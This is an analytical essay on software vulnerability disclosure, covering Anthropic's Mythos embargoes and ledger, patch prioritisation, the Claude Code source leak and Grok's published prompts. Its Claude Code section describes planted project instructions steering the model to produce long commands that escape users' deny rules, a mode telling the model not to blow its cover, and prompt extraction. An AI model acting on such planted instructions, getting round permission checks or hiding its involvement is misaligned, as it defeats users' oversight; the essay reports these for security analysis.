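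The PHP flaw shows how little an organisation controls when it closes only its own code. LBC's *'The most severe flaw in software history'* reports that 32 UK government services were offline in autumn 2026 while engineers dealt with it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, described thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw in the ten hours before it was announced, and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after. PHP's source code had been public all along, so the sudden rise after the announcement suggests that attackers respond much more strongly to learning where a flaw is than to having code they could search.

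Nesbitt-Smith told *Wired*, according to Infobae, that closing repositories without first repairing them would be the worst outcome. He said attackers probably already have copies, and a sudden closure may draw their attention to the weak points. Researchers would also lose their legal way to check for repairs. His argument is strongest for old code still in use and weaker for new code that nobody outside has seen, where an owner with good internal testing could gain something from privacy.

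Better comparisons of open and closed code may follow. The Coordination Centre plans to extend its scans to closed government code, which would make it possible to count flaws in code that was never public. Cal.com has also nearly created the study Anderson wanted by splitting one codebase into an open version and a closed one. The comparison will be imperfect because Cal.diy has fewer features and hobbyists' calendars attract attackers less than paying customers' booking data.

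## Flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview and withheld until fixed

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the AI model that NHS England named in its guidance note. It gave about 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers had a tool as good. Anthropic also ran the model on free software maintained by others and kept most of the vulnerabilities it found under embargo.

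Keeping the flaws secret depends partly on keeping the model secret, because attackers are less likely to find the same flaws while few people have a model that can find them. When other developers release comparable models, any unfixed flaw becomes easier to find, regardless of when its embargo was due to end.

### A model for selected defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, says the company withheld the model because neither it nor any other company had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and perhaps causing severe harm. If a developer released one without those safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, so it presented the restriction as temporary. It wanted to give defenders a head start, then make models of this class generally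 available once its safeguards had improved.

Anthropic's argument is more complete than the one NHS England gave for closing its repositories. Anthropic identifies the attacker (anyone who could open an account), the step that secrecy makes harder, and a condition for ending the secrecy, but it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

The argument also assumes that the model is unusually capable. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the project "a fantastic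 PR move", denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. His short post does not compare models, and the UK institute's result is some evidence against his view. But most outsiders could not run the comparison because they did not have the model.

Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that Anthropic's partners at first had to keep their discoveries confidential, which critics said left smaller organisations exposed. In May Anthropic changed the terms so that partners could share findings if they followed responsible disclosure practices. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. Tech Brew quotes an Anthropic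 spokeswoman as saying that the partners themselves had first asked for confidentiality. That is plausible, since a company with hundreds of serious unfixed flaws has commercial as well as security reasons to keep quiet about them. But some of those flaws may have been in components that other companies also used.

Anthropic soon extended access to the model beyond the original partners. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders and Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to ordinary customers. Three days later the US government used its export-control powers to recall Mythos 5 worldwide, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. By October Anthropic was widening access again. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes a programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Maintainers of free software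 can apply for the most restricted tier. The least restricted tier is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

### A sealed record of the findings

During 2026 Anthropic followed what it calls the industry's longstanding convention for embargoes. It aimed to publish the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch came sooner, to give users time to install the patch first.

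Such an embargo prevents outsiders from checking the finder's claims. A company that announces thousands of secret flaws could be exaggerating, or could later rewrite its findings to look more impressive. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a cryptographic commitment for each finding, which fixes a statement now and lets the company reveal it later.

Commitments use a hash function, a calculation that turns a document of any length into a code of fixed length. Anyone with the document can compute its code, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the code or to make a different document that produces the same code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how it applies the method:

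1. Anthropic writes the details of a finding into a file with a standard layout. The file includes the project, the place in the code, a description, the steps that reproduce the flaw, and severity ratings.
2. It computes the file's code with a public hash function called SHA-3-512 and lists the code in a public ledger.
3. When the disclosure window closes, it normally publishes the file.
4. Anyone can then compute the code again and compare it with the one in the ledger. If Anthropic had changed a single character of the file, the codes would not match.

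An attacker could try guessing the contents, computing the code for each guess and looking for a match. This would work on a short file containing only a project's name, but it has almost no chance of working on several paragraphs of technical text, because the attacker would have to reproduce them exactly.

A match proves that the text has not changed since the code appeared, but it does not prove that the flaw was real or serious, or fully prove when Anthropic found it. The commitment dates on the dashboard come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the code (Anthropic, 2026). An outsider who wants firmer proof of the date needs an old copy of the ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Anthropic can withdraw a commitment before revealing what it contained, but it keeps the code in the ledger and marks it as withdrawn. Outsiders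 can count these withdrawals, though they cannot read the files.

The ledger omits the name of the affected project until the window closes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, reveals more before its deadline. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the vendor, product, report date and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. This lets a hospital that uses the product prepare for an update, but it also shows an attacker with an AI scanner where to look, which is a greater risk now than when the trial began.

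### From findings to fixes

Anthropic replaces the old totals when it updates its dashboard. Early figures are still available on a security mailing list, where Coopersmith (2026) copied them in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* the day after they appeared. The table compares them with the totals more than five months later.

| Free software that Anthropic scanned | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
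|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 23,019 candidates were possible vulnerabilities the model had proposed, most of which no person had checked. By November, external security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. The rate may differ for the rest, because Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious. The model also overstates severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical, so they downgraded nearly a third of the real ones.

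The number of reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Over those months, the number of patches grew by a little more than three a day. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The backlog probably includes some false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

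In May Anthropic gave three reasons why so few patches had appeared: the 90-day window had barely begun, Anthropic missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement, and maintainers were already overloaded. By November the 90 days had passed for every flaw in the May total. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, they would cover only about two-fifths of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found many duplicates among its reports and removed them from the totals. Still, the recent start of the window no longer explains the delay. Overload probably explains much of it, since several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

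AI has made finding flaws much easier than fixing them. Anthropic says that businesses used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but those businesses were fixing their own code with their own staff. Volunteers maintain much free software, and they still have to check any patch an AI model writes. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, who leads a research team at the password-manager company 1Password, describes testing AI models on six severe flaws. All were less than two months old, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real patches in training. About half of the AI-written patches failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that maintainers cannot simply accept a patch that comes with a report.

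Flaws also wait in a queue before the embargo begins. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet reported many flaws that it and its reviewers have confirmed, because it lacks the capacity. In May, 827 flaws that it rated high or critical were waiting. Maintainers cannot patch flaws they have not heard of, and the 90-day clock does not start until they are told, so this secrecy has no deadline. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, calculated about five months into the project that only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer. By 2 November the share was about 13 per cent.

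Sending every report at once would probably have made matters worse, because a volunteer who receives 300 unsorted reports may overlook the most important one. It is sensible for Anthropic to check reports first and ask maintainers how many they can handle, but this means the number of reviewers limits how much protection the head start provides, however capable the model is.

Anthropic has not kept strictly to its deadlines either. In June VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without publication and 168 more that would do so within a month. In November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that were already overdue. ITHome's *AI 找漏洞太快* reports that Anthropic will start publishing the unfixed ones on 1 January 2027. Publishing them on time would have given attackers a list of open flaws. But an unenforced deadline puts little pressure on a slow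 vendor, and that pressure was Anderson's reason for having a deadline.

Much of what outsiders want to know would not help an attacker. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, noted in June that Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 ledger entries. It asked AI companies to publish combined, anonymous figures on the types of flaws, the cost of finding them, the security of different kinds of project and the companies' dealings with maintainers. These figures would have shown governments and funders where help was needed without identifying any unfixed flaws. The dashboard has since added useful details, such as the number of acknowledged reports, but not costs.

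CNA reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, far more than Anthropic found in its own scans. The number comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true effect to be at least five times larger. Anthropic's public ledger covers only findings from its own programme, so outsiders have no similar record for checking the partners' total.

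### What a patch gives away

Releasing a patch ends the embargo in practice, even if the finder publishes nothing, because anyone with both the old and new versions of a program can compare them to find what was wrong with the old one. For example, if the new version rejects very long file names, the old one probably mishandled them. Attackers can use this information to target people who haven't installed the patch.

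In free software the clue may appear sooner, because developers often correct the public code before they build the version that people install. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes his search for corrections that never reach that version. He found well-known projects that had fixed a vulnerability in their working copy but not in their latest release. The note attached to the fix often named the security advisory, so an attacker could search for it. Nisimi says his automatic scans have found thousands of these gaps. He attributes them to neglected release work in projects with few maintainers, most of whom concentrate on new features.

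Turning a patch into an exploit used to take an expert's time. The Atlantic Council cites a June report from Anthropic's security team in which Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and in the core of Windows into working exploits within hours, at an estimated cost of about $2,000 each. These are the developer's own figures for a model that most attackers could not use, and the Atlantic Council's summary gives no success rate. But Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that AI models in general are very good at this kind of analysis. Attackers are building their own tools too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* mentions that in November Google's threat researchers found an exposed server with software for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks.

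This makes the 45-day wait after a patch less useful. The wait delays the detailed explanation, but attackers already have the patch. The wait still hinders attackers who can only follow published instructions, and Swire's interviews in 2001 suggested that there were many of them, but an attacker with a capable AI model needs those instructions much less.

The period between the release of a patch and its installation therefore matters more than it did. Cal.com can close the gap for all its customers at once, but the maintainer of a free encryption library has no such control. Other companies build the library into routers and phones, each company must release its own update, and the owners must install it. (A downloaded copy of a model's weights is harder still, because the developer cannot patch it at all.)

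### Which update to install first

An organisation may have hundreds of updates waiting and a small team to test and install them. Security staff use several published aids to decide which updates to handle first.

| Aid | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone is likely to attack |
| EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System | A daily estimate of the chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days | How much damage they would do |
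| KEV, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | A list of flaws that attackers have already used | Attacks that nobody has yet confirmed |
| SSVC, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization | A decision tree that turns a few answers into an action | Whatever the questions do not cover |

The KEV catalogue comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) changed the way that civilian federal agencies must use it. Previously an agency had a fixed deadline for each flaw on the list. runZero, a security company whose research head used to run a vulnerability team at CISA, says the deadline was usually two or three weeks and sometimes much shorter, for reasons that were hard to see from outside. The new directive uses an SSVC tree with four questions:

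- Can people reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total control, or only partial control?

According to an explanation that AFCEA quotes, agencies must patch within three days if three or more of the answers point to higher risk. In the most dangerous cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* lists longer deadlines of 14 and 60 days for other combinations, while the least urgent flaws can wait until the next system upgrade. If an agency connects a machine to the public internet, the deadline for the same flaw can shorten from weeks to days.

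These aids can give the same flaw different priorities, as happened with one in Microsoft's SharePoint. Its CVSS score was 8.8, below the 9.0 threshold for a critical flaw, so an administrator who dealt with critical flaws first might have left it for later. But CISA had added it to the KEV catalogue with a three-day federal deadline, as *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules. The law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them or flaws that have no patch. The UK guidance on public code leaves teams to agree their own deadlines.

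None of these aids helps an administrator with a flaw still under embargo. Such a flaw normally has no public record for EPSS to score, and the administrator would not know which machine to protect. During an embargo, users depend entirely on the maintainer and on general precautions, such as keeping machines off the public internet and limiting what each account can do.

The four questions also leave out how long a repair takes. One way to include it is to multiply the daily chance of an attack by the harm it would do, divide by the days needed for the fix, and repair the flaw with the highest result first. The numbers in this example are invented, and harm is measured in arbitrary points.

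| Flaw | Daily chance of attack | Harm | Days to fix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 100 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 1% | 80 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A, after exposure doubles its chance | 4% | 100 | 4 | 1.0 |

Initially, one team should fix B before A, although A is more likely to be attacked and more harmful. Each day a flaw stays open, the expected harm is 2 points for A (2 per cent of 100) and 0.8 points for B. If the team fixes B first, B stays open for one day and A for five, for a total of 10.8 points. If it fixes A first, A stays open for four days and B for five, for a total of 12 points.

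If someone then connects the machine containing A to the public internet, its chance of attack doubles and A adds 4 points a day. The total would now be 20.8 points if B is fixed first and 20 if A is, so the order changes. The margin is small, and a team with uncertain estimates might reasonably choose either. Even so, an old ranking is unsafe after a machine's exposure changes. Publishing a patch or an exploit can also raise the chance of attack.

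### Shorter embargoes

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced shorter embargoes for flaws it reports from the start of 2027. The table takes the new terms from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and the old ones from Infosecurity Magazine's account.

| Step | Reported before 1 January 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
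| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |
| Silence before Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and the full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

A maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic also says it will agree to longer timetables for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

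Project Zero is moving in the same direction more slowly. It now publishes 90 days after a report, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes both organisations' reasons. Both say AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and Anthropic adds that it is "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery".

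If people often rediscovered the same flaws independently, that would weaken Rescorla's case against finding and announcing them, but neither organisation's quoted statement includes a rate of rediscovery. Anthropic knows how often other people had already reported the flaws it found, and it could publish that proportion without describing any unfixed flaw.

The effect of a shorter embargo depends heavily on this missing number. In another invented example, attackers have a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a given flaw each day, which amounts to a 36 per cent chance within 90 days but 14 per cent within 30. The shorter deadline is a large improvement if it makes the maintainer fix the flaw within 30 days. If the maintainer cannot, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker on day 30, even though there is an 86 per cent chance that none would have found it by then.

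Earlier evidence suggests that deadlines make vendors respond faster. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Google Project Zero (2019) says that one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over seven years of reports, and that another doubled the regularity of its security updates in response to the team's policy. Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so vendors had good reason to believe it would be enforced. These results mostly come from a period with far fewer reports. The threat of publication can make a company assign more engineers, but it cannot give volunteers more time to work on patches.

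The security researcher Marcus Hutchins made much the same point in ITPro, warning that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that in 2026 volunteer projects took no more than 30 days to fix each flaw her team reported, except for one that took 31. By contrast, 12 per cent of Anthropic's reports had patches by November. Volume may explain part of the difference, since a project can handle one well-prepared report much more easily than dozens. Silvanovich's figures don't show that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline for thousands of flaws.

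Deadlines can also lead vendors to fix bugs in the wrong order. Some have told Google that a tight limit makes them fix the reported bug before a worse one. Anthropic reduces this problem by giving vendors more time for less serious flaws. Project Zero treats all flaws alike because, it argues, severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find them. That may well be true of the chance of an attack, but the calculation above depends just as much on the harm an attack would do.

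The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy objects to embargoes for a different reason. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his argument that embargoes protect less than they used to because AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. In his view, an attacker does not have to repeat the original search, because the maintainers' repair work reveals the flaw. Madhavapeddy calls for faster patching and releases, but a shorter deadline helps only indirectly. Maintainers would do better to prepare the patch in private and publish it together with the new release. However, fewer people would then check the patch before it goes out, and Hoodlet's results suggest that patches written with AI need more checking.

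Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also inform affected users, but they do not have to publish the technical details.

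The duty covers a Mythos finding only if attackers start to use it. At that point an embargo has the least to protect, because at least one attacker already knows the flaw. Anthropic's seven-day limit rests on the same reasoning. The reports will still contain details that other attackers don't have, often before a patch exists, so the agencies that collect them will also hold valuable secrets.

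## Claude Code and Grok, two AI products whose internals became public

Shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its assistant that writes software. Ten months earlier xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had decided to publish the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, after someone changed one of them without permission. Outsiders examined the code and the prompts and found problems in each that users could not have learned about from the companies' announcements.

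### A debugging file

Claude Code consists of a language model, which runs on Anthropic's servers, and a program called the harness, which runs on the user's computer. The harness gives the model instructions, lets it edit files and run commands, and checks whether the user has allowed each action. Anthropic distributed the harness in a compressed form that is hard for people to read, through npm, a site where developers share packages of code.

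On 31 March 2026, the package for Claude Code version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the code the programmers wrote. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that Anthropic's build tool creates source maps by default and that the package's settings did not exclude them. The source map held the original text of about 1,900 files, totaling about 512,000 lines.

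The security researcher Chaofan Shou pointed out the file on X. Within hours, thousands of GitHub repositories held the code, and The Hacker News reported that users had copied one of them 82,000 times. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent copyright notices against the copies, but the code stayed online. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quotes Anthropic calling the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. Nolan adds that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025.

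Kerckhoffs's principle implies that the leak should have done little harm to security, because the credentials stayed private. The harness had also never been well hidden. SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025) describes how a researcher took apart an earlier version four months before the leak, using a tool to partly unscramble the code and then trying to watch the program run in a debugger. The program detected the debugger and quit, which the researcher took as a sign that there was something worth finding. The leak saved later readers this work and gave them the programmers' comments, which proved important.

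Some of what they read had little to do with security. TechSpot reports that a comment in the code put an unreleased model's false-claim rate in the high 20s per cent, worse than earlier versions. That matters to customers, though a single comment doesn't show how Anthropic measured the rate. The code could also add descriptions of fake tools to the model's traffic, to spoil the data of any competitor who trained a model on it. This defence works only while competitors don't know about it, so the leak probably weakened it.

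TechSpot and Trend Micro differ on the purpose of Undercover Mode, a feature that applies when Claude Code contributes to public software projects. TechSpot says it hides that the contribution came from Anthropic. Trend Micro says it stops the AI from accidentally revealing internal information, such as model code names, when Anthropic's staff contribute to those projects. The Hacker News and TechSpot both quote an instruction that forbids "Anthropic-internal information", which fits Trend Micro's reading, but the instruction also tells the model not to blow its cover.

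### Fake copies within a day

By 1 April criminals were offering malware labelled as the leaked code. Trend Micro found that some of the download pages appeared near the top of Google's results. People who ran the download installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer.

The criminals did not need the source code for this. Trend Micro concludes that the same group had probably been running the scheme since February, using the names of more than 25 other software brands as bait, and had added Claude Code to the list. The company found 104 repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware. Publishing the harness from the start would not have stopped the group, since some of its other bait imitated software that anyone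 could download. Secrecy arguably helped the criminals, though, by giving people a reason to search for a leaked copy.

One early alarm was probably false. Someone had registered five package names on npm that matched Anthropic's internal ones, and a researcher warned that an attacker could fill the empty packages with malware. The Hacker News later reported that Anthropic itself appeared to have reserved the names to keep attackers from using them. An attack the same day, unrelated to the leak, added to the confusion. For about three hours, npm carried malicious versions of Axios, a library that Claude Code's installation could pull in.

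### Four flaws in the harness

Two security companies, Adversa AI and Phoenix Security, soon reported flaws they had found by reading the leaked code. The table pairs their reports with the closest entries in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code. Anthropic does not credit either company in the notes, so the matches are inferences.

| Flaw | Reported or published | Nearest entry in the release notes |
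|---|---|---|
| Very long commands escape the user's prohibitions (Adversa AI) | 2 April | 1 April and 9 April, neither a clear match |
| Unsafe text in a program lookup runs as a command (Phoenix Security) | 31 March | 10 April, a probable match |
| Unsafe text in a file name runs as a command (Phoenix Security) | 31 March | 15 April, a close match |
| Unsafe text in a login setting runs as a command (Phoenix Security) | 31 March | None up to 18 April |

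The first flaw concerns deny rules, which users write to forbid particular commands. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that the harness checked each part of a command against these rules only if the command had 50 parts or fewer. For commands with more parts, it asked the user for permission without mentioning that part of the command was forbidden. An attacker could plant instructions in a public project that led the model to produce such a command. Adversa says the command might run anyway in automated settings, where nobody is there to answer.

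Adversa wrote on 4 April that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, but there are two reasons to doubt this. Anthropic released that version on 1 April, the day before Adversa published. The full release notes, in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, also list the fix Adversa cites under PowerShell, a Windows command tool, whereas Adversa had tested the separate tool for Bash commands. On 9 April Anthropic fixed a fault that let compound Bash commands get past some permission prompts. That fix is closer to the flaw Adversa reported, but the note covers rules that require Claude Code to ask before running a command, not rules that forbid the command. The public record therefore does not establish when Anthropic fixed the flaw.

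The three flaws Phoenix Security reported are all command injections, in which a program builds a command from text an attacker can influence and the computer runs part of that text as a separate command. The company's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* says that Anthropic acknowledged the reports on 1 April and closed two of them two days later as "Informative", a label for reports that need no fix. Anthropic said of the program lookup that an attacker who could set the relevant variable must already be able to run code on the machine. It said the login setting was working as designed, because it is meant to run a command the user has chosen.

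Both answers are reasonable if the user controls the settings. Phoenix replied that an attacker can often supply those settings through files in a shared project, without running any code first, and submitted eight ways to do this for the program lookup. It accepted Anthropic's comparison with Git, a widely used tool for tracking code changes, which also runs helper commands, but pointed out that Git's developers had added protections after a series of flaws. A fix that Anthropic listed in its release notes a week after closing the report on the lookup gives Phoenix some support. The fix was for "a command injection vulnerability" in what appears to be the same lookup code, though the notes describe a different feature calling it.

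The release notes up to 18 April list no fix for the login setting, and PT Security's undated vulnerability entry, *Anthropic · Claude Agent Sdk · CVE-2026-35022*, apparently has no information about one. Anthropic may never fix the setting if it continues to regard the behaviour as intended.

### Whether the leak was necessary

Someone could probably have found all four flaws without the leak, though the evidence is better for some than for others. When Adversa's testers submitted a command with 51 parts, the program displayed a clue to the flaw they reported, a message that the command had too many parts to check individually. Any user who submitted a command that long could have seen the same message, but few had reason to try. The compressed package also contained the faulty check, so a patient reader could have found it there.

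Before the leak, Check Point Research found flaws in Claude Code by testing it from outside. Its researchers read the public documentation, wrote a settings file that would open the calculator, and watched what happened when Claude Code started. The same method could have exposed the login setting. Testers also commonly try file names that contain special characters, a sensible way to look for the third flaw. It is harder to say whether outside testing would have found the lookup flaw, because a tester would have had to guess which variable the harness passed to the lookup. No public account shows that anyone had found any of the four flaws before 31 March.

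The leak clearly made the search quick. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* reports that the company began assessing the code within hours and generated 100 hypotheses, which it narrowed to eight plausible flaws and then to three confirmed ones. The company used AI models, including Anthropic's own, for much of the work. But it did not run the same search on the compressed package, so its experience does not show how much time the readable code saved.

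How much Anthropic already knew also varies. Adversa found a reference to an internal ticket about the program freezing when it checked very long commands. An engineer had added the limit of 50 in response, and explained in a comment that asking the user was a safe default, so Anthropic had chosen the limit deliberately. The same code contained a newer checker, not yet switched on in the public version, that applied the deny rules before it stopped analysing a long command. Adversa concludes that Anthropic had identified the right solution and failed to ship it. That may be so, but the newer checker shows only that someone had written the checks in a safer order. Nothing published shows that anyone at Anthropic had recognised the public version as vulnerable.

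For the file-name flaw, Phoenix points out that programmers had labelled the function that ran the command as deprecated, meaning they wanted to stop using it. They evidently disliked the method in general, but the label does not show that they knew about this use of it. Anthropic's answer about the login setting shows that the behaviour was intentional. There is no evidence either way about the program lookup.

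Outsiders learned how the flaws came about from the ticket, the comment and the label, and a customer deciding whether to trust the permission system would want to know that. Compressed code would have hidden all three, even from someone who found the flaws.

### Grok's published prompts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process. Neowin reports that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

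xAI responded by promising more checks on changes to the prompt, a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every alteration. Neowin described this as a first for a leading AI company. The Verge's report, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, found that Anthropic had made its prompts public too, and that these were the only two of the major companies it checked that had.

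In the same week, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The published prompt told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", which might have explained this, but xAI blamed the change of 14 May. Readers could not tell from the prompt alone which explanation was right. They would have needed to compare the same model's answers with and without the instruction, and only xAI could run that test on the model and code that were live at the time.

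On 6 July xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Reporters who followed the repository noticed it by the next day. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, and xAI then removed the line. The repository records the date of every edit, so outsiders could tell when the line was added and removed without relying on the company.

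On 12 July xAI attributed the replies to an update to code upstream of the Grok account. It said the update had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. It blamed some older instructions in particular, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering. The new line that reporters had found had seemed the obvious cause and may still have contributed, but reporters could not test xAI's explanation because the upstream code was private.

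That same month, users found that Grok 4, a new version of the model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison obtained the prompt from the model and found no instruction to do this. xAI later said that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it had looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. If this is right, the behaviour came mainly from the model's training. No one could have predicted it from the full prompt, although xAI corrected it by changing the prompt.

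Outsiders also cannot be sure that a published prompt is the one in use. The 14 May change affected the live system, and a repository that staff update separately would not have recorded it. Outsiders can check by getting the model to repeat its instructions and comparing them with the published text. A model can misquote its prompt or make one up, but several independent attempts that produce the same wording are fairly good evidence. This check is harder when developers train the model not to reveal its prompt.

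### OWASP's advice on hidden prompts

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, lists prompt leakage among the ten main risks for applications that use language models. But in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), it advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or rely on it to keep an application secure. Attackers who never see the exact wording can still work out most of the rules by sending requests and observing the answers. The real fault is putting a password in the prompt or relying on the model to decide who may see which records. OWASP advises developers to keep passwords elsewhere and to enforce permissions in ordinary code that the model cannot override.

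Developers have several reasons for hiding prompts, and OWASP's advice addresses some better than others. One reason is that the prompt contains internal rules. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt reveals a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and says that such information should stay confidential. The bank can reconcile this with OWASP's main advice by leaving the limit out of the prompt and enforcing it in the payment system. A customer who learns the limit then gains nothing, because the system will reject a larger payment. A threshold that triggers a fraud investigation, however, does depend on secrecy, so the bank has a good reason to keep it out of the prompt, where a few well-chosen questions might reveal it.

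A second reason for secrecy is that attackers can use a prompt's wording to plan their requests. *Module 7*, a training course from the security company F5, compares the effect of a leaked prompt to that of leaked source code. The wording probably helps an attacker a little, but it is hard to keep secret because the model reads the prompt every time it answers, and users can talk to the model. According to The Verge, people extracted the instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, including an order not to reveal its internal name, "Sydney".

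The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that ordering a model to keep quiet also makes it evasive and leads it to refuse harmless questions, while a determined attacker gets the text anyway. It adds that attackers learn from the refusals that there is something worth extracting, much as the debugger check in Claude Code encouraged the researcher at SpecterOps. The post is based on experience rather than measurements, so it does not show how large these effects are.

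Some developers also want to stop competitors from copying a prompt that took months to refine, or to avoid criticism of what it contains. OWASP's advice does not address these reasons, because they are not about security. Stopping copying is a legitimate commercial interest, but avoiding criticism is hard to defend after the public learned something important from an embarrassing line in Grok's prompt.

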